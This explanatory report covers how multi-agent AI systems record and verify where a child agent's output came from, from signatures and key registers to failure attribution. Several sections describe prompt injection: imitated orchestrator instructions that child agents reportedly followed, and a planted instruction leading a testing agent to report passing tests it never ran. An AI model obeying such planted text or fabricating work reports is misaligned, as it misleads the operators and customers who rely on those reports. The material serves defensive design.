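# Implicit and machine-verifiable provenance of child-agent output in multi-agent systems

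## Child agents, their reports, and the means of proving where data came from

A multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents divide up a task. Each agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives text, requests a search or a command, receives the result, and continues until it has an answer. Usually one agent, called the orchestrator or parent, splits the task into parts, hands them to child agents (which many products call subagents), and builds on what they return. An ordinary program, called the runtime, passes each model its text, carries out its tool calls, and starts the child agents.

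A child agent usually returns a few sentences of text. The provenance of that text is the account of where it came from and what went into producing it. A parent agent mostly infers this from context, such as the text appearing where a child's answer is expected or a log showing the child's name beside it. Provenance is machine-verifiable when a program can check the account, and reject it, without relying on the child's own claims. Such accounts seem to be rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on the records that agents leave behind and found little reporting of records with any protection against later changes. The review was curated rather than exhaustive, so it may have missed exceptions.

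### From the parent's request to the child's report

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, clearly shows the steps of a hand-over. One of its examples is a child agent named "test-runner", which can execute commands and read files.

1. The parent model writes a tool call. The call contains a prompt, a string in ordinary language that states the task.
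2. The runtime opens a fresh conversation for the child. It puts in the child's standing instructions, the prompt and the definitions of the tools the child may use. The parent's own conversation normally stays behind, so a version number that the parent forgets to mention does not reach the child through the prompt.
3. The child works. It requests a command, the runtime executes it and returns the output, and this may go on for dozens of rounds. All of it stays in the child's conversation.
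4. The runtime takes the child's final message and places it in the parent's context, meaning the text from which the parent model generates its next step.

The parent therefore has the child's conclusion but not the steps that led to it. Designers want this because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent starts three to five children in parallel. Each child searches in its own context and sends back condensed findings, which the lead agent merges into a report. A separate agent then uses the report and the documents to work out where the citations belong, a small example of reconstructing provenance after the fact. In a LangChain framework, the parent likewise gets only the child's final message, according to the forum thread *Preventing sub agents structured output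 post processing in a deep agent*.

A child that belongs to another company reveals even less. The usual protocol for such agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. In an early specification, Google made "opaque execution" a design principle, meaning that agents cooperate without showing each other their plans or tools. Ghumare (2026) explains to developers in *A2A v1.0* that the caller gets a card describing the remote agent, a task identifier, the states the task passes through, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. When the state changes to "completed", the remote side is reporting that its own work is complete.

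### A broken release and four questions

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to coordinate releases. Before the company releases version 4.2 of a program, the coordinator asks a testing agent run by another company to test it. The testing agent returns one line: "212 tests run, 0 failed". A third agent writes the release note from this line, the software company releases version 4.2, and the program turns out to be broken.

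Somebody now has to find out what went wrong, and the one line has several possible explanations. An intruder between the two companies may have changed "9 failed" to "0 failed". The line may be a genuine but week-old answer to a request about version 4.1. The testing agent may have tested the wrong copy of the program, or its model may have written a plausible sentence without running anything. The report may also have played no part, and the third agent may write the same cheerful note for every release. These explanations raise four separate questions about a child's output.

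| Question | In the example | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the testing company's system release exactly these words? | Whether the coordinator wanted them, and whether any test ran |
| Authorisation | Did the coordinator ask for this report? | Whether the testing agent did the work |
| Execution | Did the tests run on version 4.2? | Whether anyone made use of the result |
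| Influence | Did the release note rest on the report? | Whether the report deserved that reliance |

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treat origin and authorisation as separate matters for an investigator working across companies, because a credential that permits an agent to act exists before the agent has written anything and so need not be tied to what the agent later releases. Authorisation also extends above the coordinator, since a person presumably told the coordinator to prepare a release. *HDP* (2026), a protocol proposal from April of that year, starts with this human authorisation. It observes that an agent far down the chain has no standard way to verify whether a human authorised the action, what limits were set, and which intermediaries passed on the instruction.

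Whether a message influenced an outcome depends on what would have happened without it. A log can show that the testing agent sent a message but, as Wang and colleagues point out, not that the message changed the outcome. To establish that, someone has to replay the run without the message or find other evidence. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support, because a false report can influence a decision without justifying it.

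Whether the report is true is a separate, fifth question. The report can be false even if the answer to the other four is yes, for instance because the testing software counts skipped tests as passed. Even a true report doesn't guarantee that the program works, since all 212 tests can miss a serious defect. Someone has to inspect the tests or run them again to find out whether the report is true, and provenance narrows down where to look.

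### The W3C PROV model

A standard vocabulary for such accounts existed long before AI agents of this kind. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, endorsed a general data model of provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model's three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. "Agent" is broader here than in "AI agent" and includes people, companies and running software.

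In the release example, version 4.2, the one-line report and the release note are entities. The test run and the writing of the note are activities. The testing company, its testing agent and the coordinator are agents. PROV then connects them with named relations, and these line up rather well with the four questions:

- Origin: the report *wasAttributedTo* the testing company.
- Authorisation: the testing agent *actedOnBehalfOf* the coordinator.
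- Execution: the test run *used* version 4.2, and the report *wasGeneratedBy* the test run.
- Influence: the release note *wasDerivedFrom* the report.

An ordinary log line tends to lump together a command, its arguments and its result. Wang and colleagues follow PROV in separating the tool call, an activity that happened, from the tool output, an entity with content. This distinction is useful because recording a test run separately from the sentence about it makes it clear that the sentence can exist without the test run.

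A derivation requires that the thing used affected the thing produced, so use alone is not enough. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. The model does not specify how to establish that effect. Even a perfect record that the note-writing agent had the report in its context would therefore prove *used* for the activity of writing, but would not establish whether *wasDerivedFrom* holds between the note and the report.

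PROV is also only a vocabulary, so a testing agent that ran nothing can still write that its report *wasGeneratedBy* a test run on version 4.2. PROV's bundles record the provenance of the provenance statements themselves, which helps to identify who made a claim but does not stop that party from making a false one. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link in a record as instrumented if the runtime emitted it as the event happened, inferred if a person or model judged it afterwards, or declared if the agent asserted it about itself, which is the weakest case. A second label describes how the record is protected against later changes. It may be merely logged, tamper-evident (changes are detectable), or attested (backed by a signed claim from an identified party about an artefact, an event or a computing environment). The last two require some cryptography.

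### Hashes, signatures and registers of keys

A cryptographic hash function turns any string of bits into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, always produces 256 bits. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, changing a single bit of the input gives a radically different hash. The US standards institute NIST compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. Two properties in NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* matter most for the example. First, given the report, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash, so an intruder cannot swap in another report that matches. Second, nobody can feasibly find any two texts that share a hash, so the testing company cannot prepare a good and a bad report with the same hash in advance and later choose between them.

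If the hash of a received report matches one the coordinator trusts, the report is, for practical purposes, bit-for-bit identical to the text that was originally hashed. The match does not show who wrote the text, since anyone can compute a hash, nor does it show when the text was written or whether it is true. If the hash is stored next to the report, an intruder who can alter both can replace them with a matching pair. Any change to the text breaks the match, even an extra space or a faithful paraphrase. Nobody can run the function backwards, but publishing the hash of a text as predictable as "212 tests run, 0 failed" does not keep the text secret, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

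To connect a text with its sender takes a key pair, two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and may publish the public key. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message and the private key. With *m* for the message, *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *s* for the signature:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = accept or reject

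Anyone with the public key can do the second step, but producing an *s* that passes is infeasible without the private key. NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes the assurance as showing that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. In Liu and Yu's design, the message *m* is a small record that includes the SHA-256 hash of the child's output. A checker verifies the signature on the record and then recomputes the hash from the text that arrived.

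A valid signature proves only that something with access to the private key signed these bytes. A thief with a copy of the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. A signature also doesn't show that a report was written for the current request. Last week's signed report on version 4.1 still verifies today, and presenting it as the answer to a new request is called a replay. Nor does a signature show that the content is correct or harmless. Liu and Yu give the key to the runtime of the deployer (the organisation or service that hosts the agent) and keep it from the model, which they treat as untrusted. If an attacker has steered the model into writing a harmful output, the runtime still signs it, and the record accurately shows that the runtime released it.

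A signature that is secure today may also become insecure later. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 *Digital Signature Standard* to withstand a large quantum computer. In August 2024 the US government approved two further standards intended to withstand one. This hardly matters for a release note, but it may matter for records that a court or regulator could want in fifteen years.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, and an impostor can create a key pair as easily as the testing company can. The checker therefore needs a register that ties each trusted public key to its owner. An entry is often a certificate, in which a certification authority that both sides trust signs a statement that the key belongs to the company. NIST distinguishes verifying a signature, which is only the mathematical check, from validating it, which also includes assurances such as the owner's possession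 of the private key. Liu and Yu's prototype uses a simpler register, a local list of approved deployers' keys that each checker keeps.

An entry in the register proves only that the register's operator accepted this key as the testing company's, not that the company is competent or honest, or that its key is still secret. If the key is stolen, someone has to notice the theft and remove the key from the register. The entry's reliability also depends on how keys are admitted. Liu and Yu warn that if deployers can add themselves, an attacker's entry looks just like a legitimate one.

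### What a forger would have to control

Methods of establishing provenance can be sorted by what a forger would have to control to pass off a false report as the testing agent's.

Implicit provenance can be forged by controlling some of the text that the coordinator reads. If the coordinator's model attributes a report to the testing agent because the report begins "Results from the testing agent", anyone who can get that phrase into the coordinator's context can forge the attribution, including the author of a web page that another child reads. A name field that the sender fills in is no more reliable, and a log is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can write to it.

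Structural verification makes forgery harder because the check depends on how the system is built. If only the runtime can write the sender field, a forger who controls a child's output must also take over the runtime or find a flaw in it. Anthropic documents a small defence of this kind, in which the runtime looks for imitations of its own reserved tags in a child's final message and escapes them with a backslash before the parent reads it. In a log, a sender field written by the runtime can look identical to one written by the child, so a reader has to know how the system works to tell them apart. The protection also applies only within a trust domain, the set of components under one operator that are configured to trust each other's messages. When the coordinator's company receives the testing company's report, it has to treat the sender field as ordinary text, with no structural guarantee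 that it is accurate.

Cryptographic verification still works beyond that border. A forger would have to obtain the testing company's private key, take control of the runtime that uses it, or corrupt either the coordinator's register of keys or the program that does the checking. Liu and Yu assume that the runtime, key, register and checking program can be trusted, but allow for hostile models, tool results and networks. The runtime must be trusted because, inside the testing company, the only link between the child and the words the runtime signs is structural. The signature lets outsiders verify that the runtime made the statement, but adds no evidence that the statement is true.

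Even for a single signed report, the difficulty of forgery also depends on whether the forger is faking the report's origin or the execution it describes. To fake the origin of "212 tests run, 0 failed", a forger needs the key or control of one of those other trusted parts. Faking the execution may only require planting an instruction in a file that the testing agent reads, so that its model writes the sentence without running a test. The runtime then signs the false report with a signature that passes verification.

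## How orchestrators identify child output today, and why most stop there

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build multi-agent systems, usually treat a child agent as a tool, so the orchestrator receives the child's answer in the same place it would receive a web search result. Microsoft's *agents as tools* describes this as the lightest multi-agent pattern and the natural next step when one agent isn't enough. The runtime nearly always tracks which child has just returned, but it includes very little of that information with the text.

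### What the parent receives

OpenAI's *Agents* includes the source code for the company's toolkit, which makes the steps easy to follow. A developer turns an agent into a tool with the *as_tool* function. Each request for the tool carries a tool call ID, which lets the runtime match results to requests when several children run at once. The runtime copies this ID, the tool's name and the arguments into the child's run.

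When the child finishes, the runtime holds a result object. According to OpenAI's *Results*, the object contains the final output, the last agent that ran and a list of the items the run produced. The JavaScript edition adds that these items show which agent each event belonged to. By default, *as_tool* returns only the final output from this object.

LangChain's *Subagents* and the documentation of Anthropic's toolkit describe much the same arrangement with different fields.

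| Framework | What comes back as the child's answer | Identifying fields and who writes them | What the parent's model does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The final output, a plain string unless the developer defines another type | The tool call ID, which the runtime carries through the child's run | The last agent that ran and the itemised record of the run |
| LangChain | The content of the child's last message | The tool call ID, which the runtime supplies to the developer's code | The child's earlier messages and any other data that the developer does not pass on |
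| Anthropic | The child's final message | A separate piece of text with the child's ID, which the runtime adds for most children | The child's transcript, which the runtime keeps in a separate file |

LangChain warns developers about a common failure in which a child does the work but leaves the results out of its final message, the only part the parent sees. Anthropic's child ID lets an application resume a finished child, but the application has to extract the ID from the text of the tool result. The ID is in its own block, so a program that reads the blocks separately can distinguish it from a similar line in the child's report.

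An example from CopilotKit, whose software connects agents to user interfaces, has a proper sender field. The example runs on LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows. When a child returns, ordinary program code builds the message for the parent, putting the child's text in the content field and the child's name and the call ID in separate fields. The code also records the child's name, the task, the status and the result in a list of delegations. The child can write anything in the content field, including another agent's name, but it cannot write to the name field.

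Not every interface has such a field. LangChain's *processToolMessage* documents a function that marks a child as finished and takes only a call ID, the content and a status. Only the ID identifies the child, and the status is "success" unless the calling program sets it to "error".

### What is left in the text

Runtimes often keep more information about a child's run than they pass to the model. Featherless' *agentAsTool* documents Open Agent Loops, a small framework that puts the full record of a child's run in a field for the developer's monitoring code and never sends that field to the model. Cloudflare's *agent tools* retains child runs and can replay their events. A developer can usually look up which child produced a result while the records last.

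The parent's model has less information. It infers a result's source from its own request, which precedes the result in its context. That pairing is lost when the text is copied elsewhere. Suppose the software company from the release example runs the coordinator, the testing agent and the note-writing agent in one program. The coordinator copies "212 tests run, 0 failed" into its prompt for the note-writing agent. The runtime correctly records the coordinator as the source of this prompt, but unless the coordinator's model mentions the testing agent, nothing in the prompt connects the test result with that agent.

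The text may also leave the system. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe that privacy rules and system boundaries often separate generated content from the environment that produced it, so an auditor has only the final text to examine.

### Two labels for a provenance record

Wang and colleagues label each link by its origin (instrumented, inferred or declared) and its protection (logged, tamper-evident or attested). These labels help in assessing the value of these logs and identifiers. A fourth origin, derived, covers links that a program computes from an existing graph.

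The origin label applies to each link separately, so one record can mix strong and weak links. A runtime can emit the link between a child's run and its output because it handled both. It cannot emit a link showing that a decision depended on that output, even with more detailed logging. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who expect an audit to log at the step level and put the remaining effort into replaying runs and having people judge, by fixed rules, which evidence supports which claim. They also count a model's written reasoning as declared, because the model emitted that text and may cite a passage it never used.

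The two labels are independent. If the testing agent writes that it ran 212 tests and the runtime signs the message, the record is attested, but the claim about the tests is still declared.

Placing several common kinds of record on both scales is possible but takes some judgement, because Wang and colleagues label links rather than products. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what happens in software that runs across several machines. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, or timed steps, such as a call to a child. PROV-AGENT, a research system from 2025, adapts the W3C vocabulary to agents and models their prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions. An environment variable is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts.

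| Record | Origin | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Framework log | Instrumented for calls and returns, declared for what the child writes about its own work | Logged |
| OpenTelemetry trace | Instrumented for the spans, declared for any explanation by the model stored in them | Logged, unless the operator adds something |
| PROV-AGENT graph | Instrumented for what a step used and produced, declared for reasons that the agent gives | Logged, as far as its description goes |
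| Session identifier in an environment variable | Instrumented when the runtime sets it, little better than declared if the agent can change it | None of its own |

The least familiar method is to put a session identifier in an environment variable. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) notes that the coding agents Amp, Claude Code and Codex each do this when they launch a tool. An administrator can then trace a deleted storage bucket, for example, to the agent session that deleted it.

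Steele's demonstration carries the identifier into CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account. A helper program on an engineer's laptop reads the variable and requests cloud credentials. An identity service then issues a signed token that names the agent and the session, and both appear in the log entry. App Attest, an Apple feature on macOS 27, lets the service check that the request came from an unmodified copy of the helper.

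That check covers the program that reads the variable, but not the variable itself. Steele calls agent detection best-effort and points out that a malicious agent could launch a tool with a clean environment. The log entry does have a field that lists "env" as the evidence, so a later reader can tell what the attribution is based on. Steele intended the tool to improve operations rather than to lock anything down, and describes the code as AI-generated and not closely reviewed. A session identifier may also be too coarse for a parent agent, since one session can contain several children.

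### What the survey of agent traces found

Wang and colleagues' finding that records lack protection also applies to PROV-AGENT and two logging systems, AgentOps and AgentTrace, whose descriptions do not report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Wang and colleagues started their review from fifteen works, including PROV-DM and OpenTelemetry, and followed citations backward and forward until no new work met their criteria. This produced 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints, and 3 standards or specifications.

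Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this procedure. They did not search bibliographic databases. They screened and coded the works jointly, without an independent second coder, and report no measure of agreement. The preprints are concentrated in observability and runtime enforcement, the same areas where the gap in protection appears. The corpus also contains far fewer works on multi-agent provenance than on tools or memory.

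The finding also covers only what appears in descriptions of the systems. A system could sign its traces without this appearing in its paper, and a corpus made up almost entirely of papers provides little evidence about commercial products. The survey is decent evidence that research systems don't routinely protect their traces, but it doesn't establish that nobody does. Liu and Yu's prototype for signing agent outputs is one exception.

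### The case for leaving provenance implicit

Developers who stop at logs and call IDs have a reasonable argument on their side. It has four premises:

1. Within one program, the order of calls already settles which child returned which result.
2. An operator that runs all the agents also holds the signing key, so its signature protects nobody against the operator itself.
3. The reader of a child's report is a language model, and a language model cannot check a signature.
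4. Few users have asked for signed output.

If all four hold, signing a child's output means managing keys and maintaining extra code to prove something already recorded in the runtime, and the reader can't follow the proof. How well they hold depends largely on how far apart the parent and child run. The testing agent in the release example could share a process (one running program with its own memory) with the coordinator, pick up jobs from a queue, or run at another company.

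### Which child returned the text

A running program keeps a call stack, a list of the function calls that haven't finished. When the function that runs the child finishes, its return value goes to the function that called it. An outsider would need some control over the program to insert a different value, and with that control could probably also misuse any signing key the program holds. So for a child in the same process, the call stack shows which call returned the message.

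It doesn't settle who wrote the words. OpenAI's code allows at least three other authors:

- The child can hand the task to another agent, whose answer becomes the final output. The tool still carries the first child's name.
- With one setting, the output of the first tool that the child calls becomes the final output and never passes through the child's model. The "child's answer" may then be the text of a web page.
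- If the run fails, the runtime by default generates an error message and returns it in place of the answer. Anthropic's toolkit handles this differently, and never delivers an API error that ends a child early as the child's result.

The runtime has the information about which of these cases occurred and could pass it to the parent, without cryptography, in one more field that only the runtime can write.

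A queue weakens the premise considerably. In LangChain's pattern for background work, the parent starts a child, gets back a job ID, and later uses that ID to request the result. The child typically runs in a separate process or service. No function is waiting for its return value, so the parent matches the report to the child by looking up the job ID in a store. Anyone who can write to the store under that ID can supply the report.

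Mistakes also become easier. A queue may rerun a job after a crash, perhaps on a newer version of the program. In LangChain's pattern, the main agent passes the job ID when it requests a result, so if it passes the wrong ID, it gets a genuine report on the wrong job. Restricting who can write to the store protects against outsiders but doesn't stop the agent from passing the wrong ID.

Some background work doesn't carry this risk. Anthropic's child agents run in the background by default. The first tool result records only that the child has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. But one runtime handles both steps, so identifying the sender works much as it does in the same-process case.

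When the testing agent belongs to another company, the two sides share no call stack. If they communicate directly over an encrypted web connection, the connection normally authenticates the server, so the coordinator's runtime can identify whose server replied. This is a fair substitute for a call stack, but only at the moment the reply arrives. If a customer asks in March whether the testing company really sent "0 failed" in January, the software company can offer only its own log.

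### Text that claims to come from the orchestrator

Even a perfect record of which agent returned a message doesn't identify the source of each sentence in it. A child's report can contain text that the child read elsewhere, and that text can claim to come from the orchestrator. A child can face the same confusion when it opens a document containing what look like new instructions from its parent. In both cases, the model receives the claim as text in the same context as everything else.

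A participant in an online discussion of the protocol proposal *HDP* (number 7485 in the repository of AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework) reports testing this in the downward direction, from orchestrator to child. The tester placed instructions that imitated orchestrator messages into the contexts of child agents built with AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI. According to the tester, the children followed the instructions in all three frameworks.

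This is the tester's own report, and the developer of *HDP*'s signing tool opened the thread. The comment includes no success rates or model names. It makes the weakness plausible, as the design of these systems already does, but it doesn't show how often a current model would be fooled.

*HDP*'s signed delegations would probably close only part of the gap that the tester expects them to close. A runtime that checks signatures can reject a forged message that arrives through the channel for the parent's messages. It would not catch an imitation of such a message in a web page that the child opens during a properly signed task, because the task's signature is still valid.

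That situation calls for defences that make the model treat text according to the source recorded by the runtime. Wang and colleagues describe Instruction Hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by precedence, and StruQ, which uses structured channels to separate instructions from untrusted data. Anthropic's scan of a child's final message serves a similar purpose for text passing from child to parent. It escapes imitations of the runtime's own tags and puts a backslash into lines that imitate the start of a new conversation turn. When it finds imitated tags or mentions of permission settings, it also adds a line above the message listing what it found. It never removes or rewords the child's text, so a false claim in ordinary prose, such as "the coordinator has approved this release", reaches the parent unchanged.

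### Signing one's own records

If the software company runs every agent itself, it can fake a test result and sign it with its own key. A customer who suspects this learns nothing from the signature. The second premise is correct to that extent wherever the company runs its own agents.

The premise leaves out the difference between lying at the start and changing the story later. The company could send a hash of each report to an outside party on the day the report arrives. It could still lie that day, but if version 4.2 later broke in the field, it could not change "9 failed" to "0 failed" without creating a mismatch with the outside party's hash. This matters for audits because, as Wang and colleagues note, a trace's reader is often not its producer.

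When a report passes through a queue, the operator may also be several teams and services rather than the single party assumed so far. The people who administer the queue or the log may not have access to the testing agent's key. If they don't, a signature from the testing agent's runtime protects the report against them, and against an intruder who has broken into the queue but not the runtime.

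The premise doesn't apply when the testing agent runs at another company, because one party signs and another checks. The testing company can still sign a false report, but it can't later deny that the report came from its system unless it can plausibly claim that somebody stole its key.

### Checking a signature before the model reads the text

Verifying a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers. A language model generates likely text, so it can't reliably do this arithmetic just by reading the signature. If a child ends its report with "signature verified", the parent's model has no good reason to trust those words more than the rest of the report. The third premise therefore holds at every distance between parent and child.

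Signatures can still be useful to an orchestrator, because the runtime handles every result before the model does and an ordinary program can easily check a signature. The runtime could refuse a report that fails the check, or pass it on with a label. Anthropic's scan already runs at this point, but it looks for suspicious patterns and doesn't verify signatures. Because a label reaches the model as text, the runtime has to prevent children from imitating it.

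Some decisions can bypass the model. The program that publishes version 4.2 could require a valid signature from the testing company before it uploads anything, whatever the coordinator's model has concluded. This check adds little when the child runs in the same process, because the program can read the result object directly. But if the report has passed through a queue or come from another company, the signature is a more reliable basis for the decision than the model's reading of a sentence.

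### How much demand there is

There is little evidence about demand for richer records. OpenAI's *Results and state*, a guide for developers, lists the few result properties that most applications need. It describes the richer records as useful for audits, custom interfaces and deep debugging, but not as what most developers should learn first. This is a choice about teaching order, though it presumably reflects what OpenAI knows about its users.

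Some requests in AutoGen's repository suggest the opposite. The discussion *Agentic Identity and Access Management (AIAM)* drew seven comments and nineteen replies. One participant proposes a gateway that obtains an access token for an agent, so that the agent can act on a user's behalf with limited permissions. This concerns what an agent may do, and a system could fully meet the request without any evidence of what the agent later released. The *HDP* discussion is closer to the subject, but it has only four comments and six replies, and some participants are presenting their own tools.

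"Few users have asked" seems about right as a statement about developers. For a child in the same process, it's also a fairly good reason to leave things as they are, because a developer who needs to know where a result came from can usually open the trace. It is a weaker reason when the testing agent belongs to another company, because the people with the most use for proof are then customers, auditors and investigators. They can't open the trace, and they are unlikely to file requests in an agent framework's repository.

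## Working out afterwards which agent was responsible

An auditor who obtains the log of a failed run will usually want to know which agent to blame. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the log, the agent and the step that caused the failure. This is different from finding out who wrote each message, which a complete and accurate log already records. Responsibility, like influence, depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so signing every message would not establish it. In public tests on naturally occurring failures, current methods identify the right agent about 60% of the time and the right step less often.

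### What counts as the cause

Suppose the two companies in the release example both hand over their logs, and together the logs are complete:

1. The coordinator asks the testing agent to test version 4.2.
2. The testing agent runs the tests in a folder that still holds version 4.1.
3. The test program returns "212 tests run, 0 failed".
4. The testing agent reports "212 tests run, 0 failed".
5. The coordinator approves the release.

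The testing agent wrote the report in entry 4, which needs no further investigation. Entry 2 seems the obvious cause of the failure, but to confirm it, someone has to go back to that point and run the tests on version 4.2. If nine tests fail and the coordinator holds the release, entry 2 caused the failure. If the tests pass because none of them covers the defect, using the right folder would have changed nothing. If the coordinator approves the release despite nine failures, that points to entry 5.

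Most research uses a definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, write this formally. Let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Let R(τ, *t*, *a*′) be the failed run τ with a correct action *a*′ at step *t* and everything after it simulated again. The decisive step is then

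*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(R(τ, *t*, *a*′)) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at *t*\*. The definition needs the word "earliest" because a perfect coordinator would have held the release whatever the report said, so correcting the last decision nearly always works.

The definition handles combined mistakes badly. If the testing agent tests the wrong copy and the coordinator would have ignored failing tests anyway, correcting the testing agent alone doesn't save the release, and the coordinator gets all the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tries to account for such interactions using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages each participant's contribution over possible combinations of participants. So far its validation covers only synthetic cases.

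*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which takes each agent's job into account. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, the later agent is responsible, because the run was recoverable until then. Under this rule, a coordinator told to check the version number could be responsible even if correcting entry 2 would have prevented the release.

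Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An attribution method scored against such labels can't be much more exact than the labels are. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this kind of disagreement as legitimate, because annotators can hold different assumptions about how an agent should have approached the task.

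### Reading the log

The methods that need the least compute give the log to a language model and ask which agent was responsible. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the decisive error, or do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error. Reading the whole log at once requires it to fit into the model's context, and *SAFARI* observes that the logs of long runs no longer fit. It instead gives the model tools to read and search parts of the log.

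All of these methods assume that the cause is visible in the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Because testing the wrong folder is a visible mistake, a model reading the release log would probably name entry 2 even if the tests would also have passed on version 4.2.

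*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. A model first estimates which earlier log entries each entry depends on. For up to two of these earlier entries, it then checks whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully. Finally, it rereads the whole log with these findings attached and picks the decisive step.

They give an example of why the check on use matters. A program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, so the final answer is wrong even though it can be traced to a correct source.

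On four sets of logs, telling the model only about dependencies changed its step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the findings about use raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. This is decent evidence that a provenance graph alone helps only a little in assigning blame, but the model had inferred this graph, and one recorded by the runtime might help more.

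### Replaying the run with one step changed

Replay directly tests whether changing a suspect step would have changed the outcome. An investigator restores the system to its state just before that step, changes the step and lets the run continue. This requires a much more detailed log, with enough information to reconstruct everything that could affect the rest of the run, including files, tool results and the agents' contexts. Where replay is impractical, some methods predict the outcome instead. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes programming and arithmetic tasks, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict how the changed run would have ended.

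Language models' outputs also vary from run to run. If the coordinator would hold the release in three out of ten unchanged reruns, one successful rerun with a corrected step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore resamples a step from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Even restoring an identical saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of each state had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the program's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers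 saved that too, every difference disappeared. The matching hashes confirmed that the saved bytes were the same, but not that they included everything relevant. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on replay to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run.

The divergences never changed the final score, so this experiment doesn't show that replay usually misleads. Chen and colleagues found a modest benefit from letting an attribution agent rerun the system to check its tentative attributions. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of their 220 logs, and agent accuracy barely changed.

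Replay can also change who appears to have written a message while keeping the words identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and the roles of user, tool and memory. Changing the role raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. A mislabelled sender can therefore help cause a failure, so authorship sometimes matters when assigning blame.

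### Training a model to attribute failures

Replay takes a lot of compute, but it can produce labels for training a model that needs less. Zhang and colleagues give a model the failed log, the error messages and the correct answer to the task. Working forward from the first step, the model proposes a small correction, and the system reruns from that point. They label the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive one. They also damage single steps in successful runs and keep the damaged runs that then fail.

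AgenTracer-8B is a small model trained on over 2,000 such logs. It reads a log once and predicts the responsible agent and the decisive step. Half of its training reward depended on the agent and half on the step, with partial credit for near misses, so a guess one step off received about 61% of the step reward. The labels depend on how good the proposed corrections were, since a decisive step would go unnoticed if the correcting model failed to repair it.

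In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created all 9,533 failures by deliberately altering agents' inputs or outputs in successful runs. They labelled each failure with the faulty agents and the kinds of error, but not the step where the error occurred.

A trained attributor relies on new logs resembling its training logs, and Kong and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limitation. Training raised one model's agent-level F1 from 35.8 to 76.5 on their own test set, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on Who&When. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that were at fault with the share of at-fault agents that the model flagged.

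### Accuracy on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 came from agent teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The tasks come from two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. Human experts settled on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log over several rounds.

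Zhang and colleagues gave eight off-the-shelf models the whole log but not the correct answer to the task. On the Magentic-One logs, the models identified the right agent in 38% to 60% of cases and the right step in 2% to 19%. On the logs from automatically assembled teams, they identified the right agent in 37% to 65% of cases and the right step in 6% to 39%.

The agent-level figures are less impressive than they look, because there are few agents to choose from. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the 126 automatically generated cases and counts two agents in 23 of them, three in 89 and four in 9. Random guessing would pick the right agent in about 36% of these 121 cases.

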